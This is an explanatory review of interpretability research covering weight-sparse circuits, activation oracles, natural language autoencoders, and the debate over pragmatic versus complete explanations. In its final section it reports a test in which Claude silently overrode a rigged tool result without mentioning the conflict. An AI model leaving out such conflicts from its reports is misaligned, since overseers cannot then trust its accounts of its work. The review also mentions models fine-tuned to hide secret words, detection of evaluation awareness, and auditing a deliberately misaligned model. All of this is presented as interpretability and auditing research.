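A small, readable circuit can still be the wrong one. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the study with two-layer models trained on simple stories, and again usually found smaller circuits in the sparse models. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," should be followed by "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

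A second experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. In the prompts used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it didn't rely on this shortcut. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did the original task well. Many of them used the shortcut and failed on same-gender names. Even a clear explanation of one of these circuits would describe a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on.

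Some nodes also had different roles inside and outside the circuit. One distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit, so a role description has to be tested in the full model too. Drori blames the search method for these problems and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to average values, which may give more faithful circuits.

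The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Using a larger network with the same number of nonzero weights improves both ability and interpretability, but Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that researchers still find it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

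Sparse models might still help to explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for colons had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results from two tasks in a four-layer model.

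### Asking a model what an activation means

Another option is to leave the network alone and train a second model to describe what its activations contain. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The user types a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", after some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own vector h, after scaling v to the same length:

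new h = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. In some, they had to identify the instructions given to a model, and in others they had to predict the words before or after the activation.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested one oracle on 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method, although it had never been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. The researchers warn that oracles give an answer even when their confidence is low.

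Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of the model together. The first turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, measured by:

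variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation and 1 is perfect.

### How can such a description be checked?

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Some of Anthropic's results support this. For a text about a Korean dynasty, for instance, an NLA might name a king the text never mentioned. Deleting false claims hurt reconstruction more when they were related to the topic, so a false claim can help the second model reconstruct the activation.

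Closely reconstructing a model's activations does not guarantee the same behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studied edits to a model's activations meant to reproduce the effect of changing its prompt. Edits trained to match the output recovered 47.8% of the change in output, while edits trained to match the activations recovered only 20.4%.

Users can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is planning that way. For those, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Repetition also helps with oracles. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked each question in a secret-word test ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed.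 Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. An oracle can still be consistently wrong, or right only because it has reconstructed the original text and answered from that.

Interventions are a stronger check. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in the description, then converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the new rhyme appeared about half the time. The description therefore captured something that affects the output. However, Šekrst and Geld criticise a similar experiment on the grounds that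 the model may simply be responding to the content of the edit.

Researchers can also train models to answer questions about their own computations. According to Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, Li and colleagues trained models to describe features and predict the effects of activation patching, and found that a model explained its own computations better than a different model could. Anyone can check a patching prediction by running the patch. In *Would this change your answer?*, however, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour, and neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The tasks differ, so the second result doesn't refute the first.

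Anthropic already uses NLAs to audit models before release, and the method is improving. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. They also found that longer training made the descriptions worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving.

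Even an accurate description leaves most of the explanatory step undone. In the IOI task, an NLA might produce the description that the model is about to output "Mary", but this wouldn't show that head 9.9 copied the name, or that the S-inhibition heads steered that head away from "John". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't currently reveal the algorithms a model uses.

### Judging interpretability by its use

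Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team questions whether most projects need the algorithm. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, the team said it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. It now picks a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. It develops more complex methods only if these fail.

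Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic studied whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell it was being tested, simple steering (adding a vector to the model's activations) worked better than more complex methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes a similar standard, under which an insight counts if it leads to decisions or interventions outside interpretability research.

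Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran such a test. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function with parameters called "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The researchers collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Claude predicted no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder than from the conversation alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

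The tools usually identified both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The test didn't allow activation patching or other interventions, so it is weak evidence about circuit analysis. The test is also a stand-in for harder problems, since anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt.

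By the pragmatic standard, the case of the misread function may need no further work. An engineer knows which names cause the error and can avoid them, and another analyst can confirm this by repeating the test. But neither knows which components confuse the names with the range, so they can't tell what else might trigger the same mistake.

### The case for complete explanations

Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse study, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is really going on, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit supports the first claim, because knowing the mechanism helped the team find an error that it might not have thought to test for.

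*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that complete explanations could one day guarantee, for example, that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs. Success on a set of test tasks can't guarantee this. But reverse engineering hasn't produced such a guarantee for a language model either, and the proofs by Gross and colleagues cover only tiny transformers.

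Others worry that the pragmatic standard will discourage research that adds understanding but has no immediate use. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if every method has to beat simple baselines, the ones that survive will be those that improve a metric, whether or not they add understanding. It says that NLAs neither improve on baselines nor add understanding. That understates their usefulness, since agents with an NLA were better at finding the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour in Anthropic's auditing test. The DeepMind team does allow curiosity-driven research, but recommends setting a time limit and validating the results on a practical task.

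In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt (2025) thinks both sides are partly right and proposes training interpretability assistants end to end. Oracles and NLAs are examples of this approach.

### What does a user give up?

| Approach | Does it cover ordinary models? | Is there a mechanism to inspect? | What can another analyst check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | Only through bridges, which are at an early stage | Yes, down to single weights | Each node's role, by patching the full sparse model |
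| Descriptions of activations | Yes, after training a describer | No | Claims about the text, and the effects of editing a description |
| Judging by use | Yes | Only if the task needs one | Whether the method works on the task |

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Developers may be able to reuse an NLA after light fine-tuning of the original model, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs work almost as well on the fine-tuned versions.

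A user can also combine methods. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had already worked out. The researchers then built an attribution graph, in which features for "ends with 91" were active on the original question and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The researchers could read the hypothesis in plain words in the descriptions, but the evidence for the mechanism came from the graph, and someone had to interpret its features.
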